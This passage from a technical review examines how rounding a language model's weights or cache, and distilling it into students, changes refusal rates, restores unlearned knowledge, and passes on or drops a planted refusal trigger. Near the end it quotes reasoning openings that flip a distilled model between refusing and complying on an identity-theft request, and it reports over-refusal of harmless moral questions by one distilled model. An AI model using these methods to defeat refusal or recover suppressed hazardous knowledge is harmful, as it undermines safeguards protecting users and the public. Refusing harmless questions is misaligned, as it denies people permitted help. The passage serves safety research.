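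A simpler explanation is that the classifier counted garbled text as refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, rounding only the keys to 3 bits broke 18 refusals, while rounding both keys and values broke eight. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts on which the model complied only when the keys alone were rounded. Those answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. With both rounded, the answers shrank to 76 characters of mostly garbled text, which the classifier counted as refusals. Rounding more layers could have the same effect.

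A weak refusal signal doesn't rule out cancellation either, since it could be what remains after large contributions offset each other. But a layer computes its keys from the residual stream, which already contains the sum of those contributions, so rounding the keys adds the same noise whether or not they opposed each other. The sizes of the individual contributions matter only if rounding changes the outputs of the supporting and opposing heads separately. This could happen in any layer with such heads, because each head reads from its own rounded cache.

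To detect this, researchers would first need to split each prompt's refusal score at full precision into contributions from heads and MLPs, which gives the prompt's margin and cancellation ratio. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the right place to measure would be the first token of the answer, because all 465 refusals it lost at 4 bits diverged from the original answer there. In Mistral-7B, the median divergence came at the sixth token, so researchers would have to measure each answer at the point where it changed.

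Researchers would then round the cache and measure how much the supporting and opposing sides each changed. If opposition matters, prompts with higher cancellation ratios should flip more often than other prompts with similar margins. If only the margin matters, both groups should flip equally often. Researchers could also round only the keys and values that the suppressing heads read. If this weakens those heads, refusal should become stronger.

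## Quantizing the weights

Rounding the weights changes every head and MLP directly, so it could weaken the components that support refusal more than those that suppress it, or the reverse. Most chat models that run on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies of a larger original. Refusal decreases in some studies of such copies, stays the same in others, and increases in others.

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest available level. AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used alternatives, use sample text to choose rounded values that preserve the model's outputs better.

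### Unsafe and deceptive requests in Qwen3-4B

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with three compressed versions. The study used 300 prompts from each of four sets, and another language model judged the answers.

| Version | Complied with deceptive requests | Complied with unsafe requests | Succeeded on ordinary user requests | Followed explicit instructions |
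|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42.67% | 14.67% | 66.00% | 83.33% |
| 8-bit integers | 47.00% | 13.33% | 62.67% | 80.33% |
| AWQ | 45.33% | 11.00% | 62.33% | 77.67% |
| 4-bit integers | 53.67% | 19.00% | 57.67% | 82.33% |

With 300 prompts per set, some of these gaps could be chance. For two independent samples of size n, the standard error of the difference between rates p₁ and p₂ is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

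For deceptive requests at 4-bit integers, the rise of 11 percentage points is 2.7 times its standard error of 4.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For unsafe requests, the rise of 4.3 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10. The drop under AWQ is about as large relative to its standard error, so these figures support the claim that AWQ makes the model safer about as well as the claim that 4-bit integers make it less safe. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive, but it would need the individual results.

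A larger test in the same study does suggest a real increase in compliance. On 426 unsafe requests scored by a different judge, compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1% with 4-bit integer weights, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. But this judge's compliance rate for the original model was more than twice the rate in the table, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge.

Success on ordinary user requests also fell, by 8.3 points, when the weights were quantized to 4-bit integers. This was a larger change than for unsafe requests. Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven pattern "jagged robustness" and suggest that tasks requiring subtle judgment degrade most.

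The result also depends on the format. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) rounded the same model to a different 4-bit format, NF4, and gave it 313 forbidden requests. The share of harmful answers was 4.8% both before and after rounding, while refusals rose from 70.6% to 72.8%. Refusals also rose in Qwen3-8B, from 75.4% to 78.9%, although changes this small could be chance.

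They also measured whether the models still recognized danger. They looked at the words that the internal state made most available just before the answer began, and counted those related to danger or refusal. They calculated how often a harmful prompt produced more such words than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. In Qwen3-4B, the rate was 97.3% at 16 bits, and NF4 lowered it by 0.4 points. The largest drop was in Qwen3-1.7B, where the rate fell 4.1 points from 89.5%. Recognition of harm therefore seems to survive this kind of rounding fairly well, at least in the larger models.

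### When broken answers count as unsafe

Agnihotri and colleagues found a much larger effect in Qwen3-1.7B. Quantizing the weights to 4-bit integers raised the model's rate of unsafe compliance on 450 requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But many of the answers no longer made sense. When asked for an insult, for example, the model kept repeating variations of "I'm not insinuating".

To count such failures, they marked an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The share of incoherent answers rose from 3.1% to 42%, and the score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

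These figures show that the judge counted many broken answers as compliance. Of the 450 answers, 189 were incoherent, but the judge found only 101 that did not comply, so at least 88 were both incoherent and "unsafe". The number of unsafe answers rose by 94. Some of the 88 may have contained harmful text between the repetitions, and the model might have complied with some of those requests anyway. The overlap therefore does not account for the whole increase, but it does make the increase a poor measure of lost refusal.

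Small models seem especially prone to such breakdowns. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ kept 80.7% of their above-chance performance at 1.7 billion parameters, 95.4% at 4 billion and 98.1% at 14 billion.

Even when answers are readable, the detector can create part of the effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the refusal rate that a detector reports as

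m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

where π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and c is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. If s and c stay the same after rounding, the reported change is (s + c − 1) times the true change. Any detector that does better than chance can then understate an effect but cannot reverse it. If rounding changes how a model phrases its refusals, however, s can change too, and the detector may report a loss that never happened.

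One study tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters on 520 harmful requests, before and after rounding their weights to the 4-bit format NF4. The refusal rate, measured by keyword search, fell by 4.7 percentage points after rounding. Using a sample labeled by two people, the study estimated that 2.6 of those points were harmful compliance, 1.0 were harmless answers that did not refuse, and 1.1 were refusals that the search missed.

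This breakdown is uncertain because it assumes that, for a given automated verdict, people would label answers the same way at both precisions. A 2.6-point shift in the harmful share would cancel the estimated rise, and the sample was too small to rule out such a shift. However, a separate safety classifier found a similar rise in harmful answers, of 3.9 points.

On harmless requests, refusals rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the average over all eight models barely changed.

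### Refusal losses that quality scores miss

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quality check would catch lost refusal, as it would if lost refusal were only a symptom of general damage. The test covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about seven billion parameters. The paper labeled a combination "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than two points while refusals fell by at least ten.

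Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, GPTQ lowered refusals in Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points while the quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by 8.5. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models locally, changed refusals by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, according to the main judge.

The rise in quality is odd, since rounding rarely improves a model that much. Some other difference between the versions, such as how the software formatted the prompts, might have contributed to both changes. A second judge agreed with all the hidden-danger labels, which makes a judging error less likely but is not evidence against such a difference.

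AWQ and GPTQ weaken refusal in some tests but not in others. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that an audit of 66 quantized models by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found no method that was consistently the safest. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ each lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ had no clear effect and GPTQ made it comply less often. Kadadekar and Kaya used different prompts and different copies of the model.

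Kadadekar also looked for an internal cause. The refusal direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this ratio did not distinguish versions that lost refusals from versions that kept them, so it is weak evidence that refusal depends on a few vulnerable parts.

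### Comparing the real rounding error with random errors

Kaya's main experiment used two tests to check whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. In one, the model received a harmful request along with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the other, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and generated the whole answer itself.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits had opposite effects on two models. Qwen2.5-3B continued the forced answers into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Human labels, all by Kaya, gave a larger but less certain increase of 19.4 points. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. A newer version of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

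Rounding the cache can also raise the refusal rate. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 65.3% to 76.6% with a 3-bit cache, though garbled answers may account for some of the increase.

Kaya then separated the size of the rounding error from its pattern. If W is a weight matrix and E is its rounding error, the altered model has weights

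W + aE

where a = 1 gives the 4-bit model, a = 0.5 halves the error, and a = −1 reverses it. Kaya also built three models in which the errors were shuffled within small groups of weights, and three with Gaussian noise of the same size.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
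| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed rounding error | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The effect grew almost in proportion to a. Half of the rounding error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed its predictions of ordinary text.

Kaya concludes that the direction of the shift depends on the specific rounding error. This does not mean that rounding is systematically biased for or against refusal. The six random errors shifted Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about five. The real error's effect is less than two standard deviations from the average of the random ones, so it might just be an unusually large draw from the same distribution.

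Rounding happens only once, so a random error can shift refusal scores consistently across prompts. If a prompt's refusal score changes by g·E for a small error E, where g is the score's sensitivity to each weight, then prompts with similar sensitivities all move in the same direction. A different random E would move them by a different amount, perhaps in the opposite direction. This would explain why studies of different 4-bit copies disagree, and why the effect reversed when Kaya reversed the error. So even if independent errors in the weights would produce equal numbers of lost and gained refusals on average over many copies, they need not do so in any one copy.

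Opposing components could make refusal more sensitive to such errors, but so could thin margins. Kaya did not measure separate contributions to refusal, but cites an experiment by Razan and Shivam (2026) that provides some evidence for thin margins. In that experiment, the refusals that failed were those that had been weakest in the original model.

The refusal direction explains only part of the shifts. In Qwen2.5-3B, rounding moved the internal state away from refusal, and applying the rounding error in reverse moved it slightly toward refusal. But another 4-bit format moved the state almost as far away from refusal without making the model more compliant.

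Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the judge's label for 3 to 10% of the forced answers, while the overall rate stayed about the same. So if a few prompts switch from refusal to compliance, that is weak evidence that rounding has damaged refusal.

### How later layers counteract rounding errors

Rounding the weights does little damage, even though each layer of a quantized model adds an error to the residual stream and these errors could add up over dozens of layers. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* that later layers partly cancel the errors they receive. They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues whose comparison of refusal detectors is described in the previous section.

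They ran the original and quantized models on the same text and compared the residual streams. Let Δhₗ be the difference between the streams after block l, and Δuₗ the difference between what that block writes in the two models. Since each block adds its output to the stream,

Δhₗ = Δhₗ₋₁ + Δuₗ

and the squared length of the error becomes

‖Δhₗ‖² = ‖Δhₗ₋₁‖² + ‖Δuₗ‖² + 2Δhₗ₋₁·Δuₗ

The last term is negative when the new error points partly against the inherited one. If the inherited error has length 3 and the new one has length 1, the squared length of the total error grows from 9 to 10 when they are at right angles. When the angle is only slightly wider, about 100 degrees, the last term is −1 and the total error does not grow.

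In Qwen3-32B, this counteraction cancelled 63.4% of the error that the blocks added, measured relative to the length of the stream. The stream's growth cancelled another 18.4%, because the same error is a smaller fraction of a longer stream. In a randomly initialized model of the same design, the two effects together cancelled only 0.09%, and the final relative error was 6.7 times as large. Rounding had changed the weights of both models by nearly the same proportion, so the difference must come from what Qwen3-32B learned in training.

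Chen and colleagues tested the importance of counteraction by changing the direction of the new errors in blocks 17 to 48 while keeping their length:

- To remove the effect, they turned each new error to a right angle with the inherited one. The final relative error became 2.94 times as large.
- To reverse it, they flipped the new error wherever it opposed the inherited one. The final relative error became 8.41 times as large.

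Both changes also made the model's predictions differ much more from those of the original.

Almost all of the counteraction came from the blocks' response to their altered input, and less than 0.1% came directly from their own rounded weights. The counteraction therefore resembles the self-repair described earlier. In this case, opposition inside the network protects the model's behavior, and removing it makes the model more fragile.

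However, this opposition is between errors, not between components that support and suppress refusal. Two blocks' contributions can point the same way in normal operation even if their errors point in opposite directions. In Qwen3-32B, the error a block added opposed the error it inherited in 82.5% of blocks, but most blocks' full outputs pointed partly in the same direction as the stream they received.

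The final output layer provides some further protection. Quantization error rotated the final state by about 12.5 degrees on average, but changed the angle between that state and a typical word's output vector by only about 0.16 degrees. High-ranking words were the most stable. But the model's first choice of word still changed at 8 to 13% of positions, so quantization could reverse a close choice between refusing and complying.

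Chen and colleagues measured next-word predictions on ordinary text and did not measure refusals. Counteraction could shrink the total error but still leave enough of it along a direction that matters for refusal to change whether the model refuses.

Zhou and colleagues likewise found that errors can shrink, persist or grow as they pass through the layers, and that larger models amplify them less. They also showed that the same rounding error affects tasks differently, depending on how strongly each task activates the directions in which the weights changed. Refusal could be unusually vulnerable to such errors, but Zhou and colleagues studied only general abilities.

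### Repairs and what they imply

One approach is to change what the quantizer tries to preserve. Standard methods keep the model's outputs as close as possible to the original, which gives no special weight to safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use two reference models, the aligned model and the base model from before alignment training. They adjust the transformations applied before rounding to minimize

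loss = KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the aligned one, using the 500 words the aligned model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 words on which the two references differ most. They set α to 0.75.

The method assumes that rounding moves a model back toward its base version, which could happen if alignment had changed the weights only slightly. With weights and activations at 4 bits, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a safety test from 57.5% to 60.1%, compared with 62.6% before quantization. The gains were below one percentage point in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. But the test measures accuracy on safety questions, not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

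Simple rounding also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 37.5%, well below the base model's 50.3%. Reverting to the base model's behavior cannot explain a score that low, and the rounded model had also become far worse at predicting ordinary text.

A result from Prosvirnin and colleagues gives some support to the idea that quantization can erase edits to a model's weights. They tested a copy of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove refusal. Rounding the weights to 4 bits partly restored the model's recognition of danger, and harmful answers fell slightly, from 90.4% to 87.5%. They suggest that rounding had blurred the edit. Rounding could also blur the changes made by alignment training, and it may explain how unlearned knowledge returns after quantization.

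Q-resafe is another repair, intended to restore safety after quantization. Wee and colleagues describe it as patching the quantized model with additional safety data and storing some weights at higher precision than others. The success of such a patch is little evidence of what weakened refusal, because new safety training could strengthen refusal whatever the cause.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They first train a probe at each layer of the aligned model to separate harmful from harmless requests. When they quantize a fine-tuned copy to 8 bits, they choose the scaling and clipping of its weights to keep activations for harmless requests close to their previous values and move activations for harmful requests to the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

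When 20% of the fine-tuning data was malicious, this lowered the rate of harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 51.0% to 11.0%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The result shows that the choice of quantization settings can substantially change refusal in a chosen direction, which fits Kaya's finding that the pattern of the error matters as well as its size. It does not show what damage rounding causes, because the damage here came from fine-tuning.

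A fourth repair prepares the model before rounding. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct appeared earlier, suspect that safety training leaves a sharp boundary between refusing and complying. Their method therefore trains on randomly disturbed weights. For weights θ, a random direction v and a small step β, it estimates the slope of the safety loss f as

[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

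Following this estimate lowers the average loss in a neighborhood of the current weights, which should leave the model less sensitive to small changes.

Most of the improvement came before the extra training on disturbed weights. Rounding the original model's weights to 4 bits had raised its compliance with harmful requests by 10.3 points. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, the same rounding raised compliance by only 2.3 points, from 6.7% to 9.0%. When the extra training was restricted to the most sensitive layers, compliance after rounding stayed at 9.0%. A version that did not select layers lowered it to 6.7%. With activations also at 4 bits, the restricted version lowered compliance from 14.7% to 12.3%, and the other version lowered it to 14.0%.

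The large gain from ordinary safety training suggests that thin margins were part of the problem, since more training on refusals should move prompts further from the switching point. Weaker suppression of refusal could have the same effect. Comparing prompts with similar margins, as proposed above for cache rounding, could help separate the two explanations.

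## Suppressed knowledge after quantization and distillation

Rounding a model's weights can also undo unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. Like refusal training, unlearning stops a model from writing something it could write before. True removal would leave the model as if it had never seen the text, but *Position* (2026) points out that many so-called unlearning methods have other aims, such as making certain outputs less likely or training the model to refuse. The knowledge may then remain in the weights. Rounding often lets the model use it again, while distillation into a new model tends not to pass it on.

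### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, fine-tuned models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then tried to make them forget part of that material. Most of the methods they tested minimize

loss = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget falls as the unwanted text becomes less likely, L_retain penalizes damage to related knowledge that the model should keep, and α sets the balance. For the first term, they used either gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, or negative preference optimization (NPO), a version of DPO with only rejected answers. For the second, they either continued training on the related text or kept the model's predictions on it close to the original's. They also tried both forgetting methods without the second term, which reduced the models'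 scores on the related material to zero.

They then rounded the weights to 4 bits. With the four methods that protect related knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding. The table shows the results for the novels, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct text. Each cell gives the score at full precision, then at 4 bits.

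| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about related material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions kept close | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
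| NPO, continued training | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, predictions kept close | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The question scores make the recovery look larger than it is, because at 4 bits a model fine-tuned without the novels already scores 65% as high as the original. Recitation is a clearer test, because the model fine-tuned without them can recite very little. Three of the four unlearned models recovered most of their ability to recite.

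Rounding also moved every score on related material close to the rounded original's 50.5, including the scores it improved. Random damage would not normally improve a model, so the rounded models seem to have returned to something like the original. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much suppressed knowledge as simple rounding did.

### Small edits and coarse steps

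Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning raises a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both values round to 0.4, so quantization erases the change. A change to 0.46 would survive, because 0.46 rounds to 0.5.

Unlearning changes the weights only slightly because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities, and because the retain term discourages change. Three common benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Rounding steps are 16 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8 bits, which would explain why only 4-bit rounding restored the knowledge.

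*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured these edits in a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Unlearning left 83% of the weights unchanged, and the average change was 0.00003. After 4-bit rounding, 99.94% of the weights matched those in the original model after the same rounding. The quantizer used a single step size for each weight matrix, which is coarser than most 4-bit formats, so the overlap would probably be smaller in practice.

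This explanation requires small edits but no opposing components. The arithmetic is the same for a single weight, whatever the other weights do.

However, an edit can survive in the model as a whole even if rounding erases it from most weights. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding levels 0.1 apart, adding 0.02 to each makes about a fifth of them round to the next level up. Those weights change by 0.1 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.02.

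Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found this pattern in an edit with a different purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences generated by a copy of the model that they had told to prefer pandas. The sequences contained no reference to pandas, yet the trained model named the panda as its favorite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. Two 4-bit formats preserved more than 99% of the edit, measured along its original direction, but one raised the preference to 61–67% and the other lowered it to 28–30%.

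The learned behavior therefore changed a lot even though the edit survived. Shuffling one format's rounding errors within small groups of weights left the preference at anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength, measured relative to the neutral models. As in Kaya's experiments on refusal, the effect depended on the arrangement of the errors as well as their size.

### A narrow region of forgetting

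Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer another explanation, which does not require the edit to vanish. They argue that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, and that rounding moves the model out of it. For weights W and a rounding error E, the loss after rounding is approximately

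L(W + E) ≈ L(W) + g·E + ½ E·HE

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. If the curvature is high, even a small error can raise the loss a lot. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, the forgetting loss rose much more steeply than the loss on retained material.

Both explanations may be partly right. Unlearning tunes its edit to the exact values of the other weights, so the edit could lose its effect once rounding has changed all of them, even if the edit survives on average.

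To make forgetting more durable, Wang and colleagues simulate rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. In one test on the news articles, this lowered the 4-bit score on questions about the forgotten material from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues report for a rounded model fine-tuned without those articles. The score on retained material also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9. The improvement is consistent with both explanations, because training with simulated rounding could favor edits large enough to cross a rounding boundary as well as flatter solutions.

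### The cost of larger edits

Zhang and colleagues tried to make edits persist after quantization by raising the learning rate and changing only the modules most relevant to the unwanted text. With one method, the 4-bit recitation score for the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on related material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another, the 4-bit recitation score fell from 17.9 to zero, but the model also scored zero on a test of general factual knowledge.

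Larger edits do not always cost this much. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights W and train two small matrices A and B, whose product gives the edit:

W_new = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the edit can have, and α scales the edit's size. This restriction allows higher learning rates. In one test on the novels, the restriction raised the 4-bit score on related material from 50.2 to 58.1.

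Pushing the model's outputs further from the original's is not enough to preserve forgetting at 4 bits. Mishra and Mehreen present a penalty that does this as a solution, but the rounded models' recitation scores on the news articles ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 with the penalty, compared with 24.4 without it. The penalty acts on outputs, and many small weight changes can add up to a large change in an output.

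Quantization restores less suppressed knowledge after some newer unlearning methods. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the recitation score for the news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, but it raised the score on questions about them from 19.4 to 28.8.

### Whether refusal training has the same weakness

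Training after the main phase can leave other kinds of small edits. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on a few stylized dialogues. This raised the model's score for the new style from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2. Rounding to an 8-bit floating-point format lowered the style score to 1.081 but did not lower the model's general scores.

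They then adjusted the scale of the rounding levels. Minimizing the rounding error lowered the style score to 0.260, almost back to the base model's. When they preserved the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each weight, the score rose to 1.718, even though the total rounding error was more than twice as large. This is good evidence that rounding erased the edit in this case, because a larger random error should have done more damage.

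But DeepSeek-V3 may be a special case. Its developer released the weights in an 8-bit format, so the original weights were already at rounding levels. If quantization uses the same levels, it erases any edit smaller than half the gap between them. In most models, the weights lie between levels, so some small edits push them over a rounding boundary.

Refusal training could be vulnerable in the same way, since DPO can change a model's behavior while barely changing its weights. But most 4-bit copies keep most of their refusals instead of reverting to the behavior of their base models, so rounding does not routinely erase these edits. Masud and Shefa also trained models on text that stated the panda preference openly, stopping after nine steps, when the preference was about as strong as in the models trained on numbers. It stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 times its original strength in every format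 they tested. The models trained on numbers had taken 342 steps and had larger edits, but their preference was much less stable, so small size alone does not make an edit fragile.

### What a fresh student leaves behind

Distillation is another way to test whether a model has lost knowledge or only suppresses it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model only on English, as an example of perfectly forgetting Korean. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

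Both students learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues then trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same outputs but have very different hidden abilities.

As a simplified example, suppose two components add up to a score for some piece of knowledge. In the original model they contribute 10 and 0, and the training target is a total of 1. If gradient descent changes both contributions at the same rate, it lowers each by 4.5, leaving 5.5 and −4.5. A student that starts from 0 and 0 and learns to match the same total ends at 0.5 and 0.5. After training, the original model has a cancellation ratio of 10, and deleting its second component would raise the score to 5.5. The student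 has a ratio of 1 and no suppressed knowledge to uncover.

The loss in distillation depends only on outputs, so it does not reward a fresh student for building a large contribution and another that cancels it. A model that already has the large contribution can match the same outputs by adding one that opposes it. Lee and colleagues did not measure opposing contributions, so their results fit this account but do not confirm it.

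In practice, developers rarely have a perfect model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used three existing unlearning methods to suppress Korean in some models and multiplication and division in others, then distilled the unlearned models into randomly initialized students. These students relearned the removed ability more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it. Distillation helped less when the unlearned model had kept more of the unwanted ability and lost more of its other abilities.

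Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model and then repaired it by distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α made relearning slower but required more training. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant to relearning as a model trained without the unwanted data, for 60 to 80% of the compute.

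The results were weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where the aim was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. The method slowed relearning but lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

### Looking for suppression inside small networks

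*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning and distillation in two-layer networks small enough that their knowledge can be read from the weights. The networks learned to recognize whether any of several logical rules applied. Some neurons detected the rules and others suppressed false alarms. Unlearning by gradient ascent made a network stop recognizing one rule but barely changed the relevant weights in either group of neurons, so the forgetting did not come from large new suppressing components.

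The unlearned networks relearned the rule after a median of 7 passes through examples of it, compared with 17 for students distilled without those examples. Training only on other rules also restored the lost rule in 46% of the unlearned networks and in none of the students. The weights moved almost directly back along the path on which an unlearning method had moved them, so random drift does not explain the recovery.

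Suppression can also come from a single bias, a constant added before the activation threshold. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained one output of a small autoencoder to stay silent. When they restored only that output's bias, its ability to distinguish inputs with and without the feature rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. This resembles a fixed threshold more than two opposing components. When this training could also change the encoder, restoring the bias no longer helped.

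Language models seem to retain suppressed knowledge too. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after unlearning with gradient ascent, models still partly recognized the people or things they were supposed to have forgotten.

### Refusal in distilled models

A student that copies only what its training data shows may fail to learn refusal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that refused almost every request containing a planted trigger. Students inherited little of this behavior when trained on the teachers' written answers, but could inherit much more when trained on their full output probabilities. Ordinary refusal is also conditional, so it may transfer poorly if the training data contains few harmful requests.

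*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made aligned students comply with more harmful requests, and that prompt templates amplified this effect. Training students to imitate refusals can also make them less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found this in students trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though o1-mini had complied with only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts. The paper suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's small flaws.

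Distillation meant to improve reasoning often weakens safety as well. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a systematic decline in safety, whether or not the distilled models reason before answering. The size of the decline depends on the distillation method. In *aiXamine* (2026), distillation from DeepSeek-R1 left Llama and Qwen base models with almost no resistance to attacks, while another method applied to the same base models reduced their resistance only moderately.

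The damage can also make a model less compliant. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled reasoning model refused 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the Instruct model. It also protected private information better, leaking it 49.7% of the time in one attack, compared with 96.5% for the Instruct model. As with pruning, weaker support for refusal cannot by itself explain the extra refusals.

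A student model also doesn't have to inherit its teacher's faults. The method in *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher that refuses nearly everything, including harmless instructions, but the students became safer without becoming overcautious.

### One opening sentence

The reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show that refusals inherited from a teacher model can be superficial. DeepSeek trained these students on about 800,000 of R1's answers. R1 had received safety training with reinforcement learning, but no such training is documented for the students.

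Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied the eight-billion-parameter Llama version, one of the models with a refusal cliff. They selected prompts for which the written reasoning largely determined whether the model refused, then cut the reasoning off at successive sentences and let the model continue. In many cases, the first sentence already determined whether the model would refuse.

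They tested several opening sentences for the model's reasoning about an identity theft request, all with nearly the same content. When the reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to commit the crime, the model refused in all 15 runs. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do so, the model almost always complied, with an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen version, distilled from the same teacher, scored 0.13 with the first opening and 1.00 with the second.

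Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited the pattern from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test the teacher. The first opening also describes a request from someone else, while the second presents the crime as the model's own problem to solve, and this difference might affect models with other teachers too. GPT-OSS-20B, which received explicit safety training, reached its decision more gradually, but it is also larger.

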